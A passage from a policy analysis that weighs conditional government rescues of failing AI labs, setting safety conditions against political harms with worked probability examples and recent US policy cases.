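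For example, suppose the safety terms would reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by two percentage points, which makes *S* $20 billion. With weak safeguards, the conditions are worth having if the political harm would be below about $9 billion, and strong safeguards raise that limit to about $49 billion. Nobody can reliably estimate in dollars the harm done by a chatbot that flatters the government, so people who agree on every probability could still disagree about the rescue.

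In this example, keeping political terms out makes more difference than enforcing safety terms. If an independent tester raised *e* to 0.7 and nothing else changed, *S* would have to exceed about 1.2*H*. If a closed list of conditions lowered *p* to 0.2 instead, *S* would have to exceed only about 0.7*H*.

The inputs also affect one another. A closed list needs an act of Congress, and a Congress that could pass one might also be able to pass a testing law for every lab. A rescue would then add less. If *n* fell from 0.7 to 0.3, even the rescue with strong safeguards would need *S* to be nearly as large as *H*.

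The calculation is enough to choose between a conditional and an unconditional rescue, provided the unconditional one would bring no political favors. Comparing a conditional rescue with bankruptcy also requires subtracting the expected loss of public money and the harm from encouraging reckless investment, then adding any damage the rescue would prevent. If a lab's customers could easily switch to a competitor, rescuing it might be worse than letting it go bankrupt, even with excellent safety terms.

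### Harms that cannot be undone

The formula treats *S* and *H* as fixed amounts, but both depend on how long the terms last. Suppose a lab with strong safeguards repays after two years, which ends its safety duties, while the military uses an unrestricted copy of its model for ten. Two years of safety terms are worth 0.49 times the yearly benefit, and ten years of political terms do as much harm as one year of *H*. The yearly benefit must now be twice the yearly harm, which is almost as high as the requirement with weak safeguards. If the safety duties also last ten years, the yearly benefit again needs to be only 0.4 times the yearly harm.

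The harm from an old copy should shrink as better models replace it. But some uses, such as surveillance, may not need the newest model.

A few harms could last indefinitely. Officials might use a rescued lab's models to stay in power, which counts toward *H*, or a terrorist might use an untested model to start a pandemic, which counts toward *S*. Either harm could be so large that the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about a very unlikely event, and people will reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they fear coups or pandemics more.

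One way to reduce this problem is to prefer conditions that a later government or court can reverse. A lab can release a wrongly delayed model a month later, but nobody can be sure of recovering an unrestricted copy that an official wrongly obtained. A temporary power to delay releases is therefore less dangerous than a right to a copy, although officials could abuse both.

### Powers that pass to the next government

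Officials who negotiate a rescue can't choose who will use its terms later, and the rights that Washington acquired in recent share purchases can last for years. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the Pentagon can buy more shares in the rare-earth miner MP Materials at a set price for ten years. That right dates from July 2025, so it will outlast two presidential elections. The government may also buy another 5 percent of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip factories. A lab rescued in 2027 would be dealing with a different president by the end of January 2029.

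In the strong-safeguards case, the chance of political terms is 0.2. Suppose instead that the contract creates a power that each of three successive governments has a 20 percent chance of misusing. The chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If the harm is the same whichever government does it, *S* must then be about as large as *H*, rather than 0.4 times as large. The three chances may not be independent, since one government's abuse could tempt the next to copy it or provoke Congress into taking the power away.

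A later government may also make better use of the safety terms. An administration that cares little about testing might sign a testing clause to reassure Congress, and its successor might enforce the clause. The new Congress could help sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democratic committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, so in 2027 those leaders would probably demand to see the terms of any rescue.

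A general law has the same inheritance problem. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and every new president would inherit that authority. Legislatures can also withdraw protections. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A ten-year contract could outlast such a law, provided the government didn't waive its rights under the contract.

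### Governments that want only one kind of term

A government eager to write political terms may have little interest in safety. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of government. One writes political terms 90 percent of the time and safety terms 20 percent of the time, while the other writes them 30 and 80 percent of the time. The averages are still 60 percent for political terms and 50 percent for safety terms, as in the weak-safeguards case. But *S* must be about eight times *H* under the first government and only about two-thirds of *H* under the second.

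The average is therefore a poor guide once a lab needs money, because everyone will know who is in office. A person could reasonably support a conditional rescue under one president and oppose the same rescue under another. This isn't necessarily partisan, but it requires evidence about each government's interest in safety.

The Trump administration's record is mixed. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Keith (2026) reports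 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

The White House has said it wants one "minimally burdensome" national standard, so it may have opposed the Utah bill partly because it came from a state. The same administration restricted two Anthropic models in June over a security worry, and its purchasing clause requires vendors to report weakened safeguards. These officials seem more willing to intervene case by case than to accept rules that others have written in advance. In a rescue, they might prefer a vague duty to cooperate on safety over a fixed test. Such a duty would give them another way to pressure the lab, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone tested its models.

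### Pressure without a rescue

A rescue might add almost nothing to the government's power. In June 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay the wider launch of a new model, which OpenAI did, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. Neither company needed federal money. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026) lists other reasons a lab wants good relations with Washington, including export controls, energy access and approvals for infrastructure. If officials can already get what they want through these, opponents of a rescue are objecting to a power the government has without the loan.

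This objection weakens the case for a rescue as well as the case against one. If the state could impose 90 percent of its political terms without a rescue, *m* in the formula would be 0.1. In the weak-safeguards case, the harm would fall to 0.06*H*, and *S* would need to be only about 0.4*H*. But a government that can stop a release without a rescue can also demand some safety testing without one. If *n* fell to 0.2, with *m* still at 0.1, the gain would be 0.04*S*, and *S* would have to exceed 1.5*H*.

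Healthy companies have yielded to some demands but not others. OpenAI accepted a delay that lost it some sales, and Nvidia's board took back a chief executive who had run the company successfully. But Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, and vendors got the GSA to drop the ban on refusals, because they had enough money to wait, which a failing lab would not. The share that the state couldn't impose without a rescue is therefore probably low for a short delay and high for a lasting content rule or the removal of military limits. The assumed 0.5 is an average of very different demands.

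Refusing to rescue the lab wouldn't make it independent again, since officials could still frighten its customers or reject its buyer. A rescue could even restore some of its ability to refuse officials' demands, if it supplied enough money at the start for the lab to become profitable. The Revolving Door Project complains that bailed-out financiers "will only be grateful until a better offer comes along", but a recovered lab with another source of money would also be able to defy a president.

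The danger is greater if the government pays in small installments to a company that keeps losing money. With each payment, the government can enforce the tests again, but it can also ask for something else. An ownership stake could prolong the relationship by giving the government a financial reason to pay again, a risk that The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* also raises. The lab might then never be able to refuse the government's demands.
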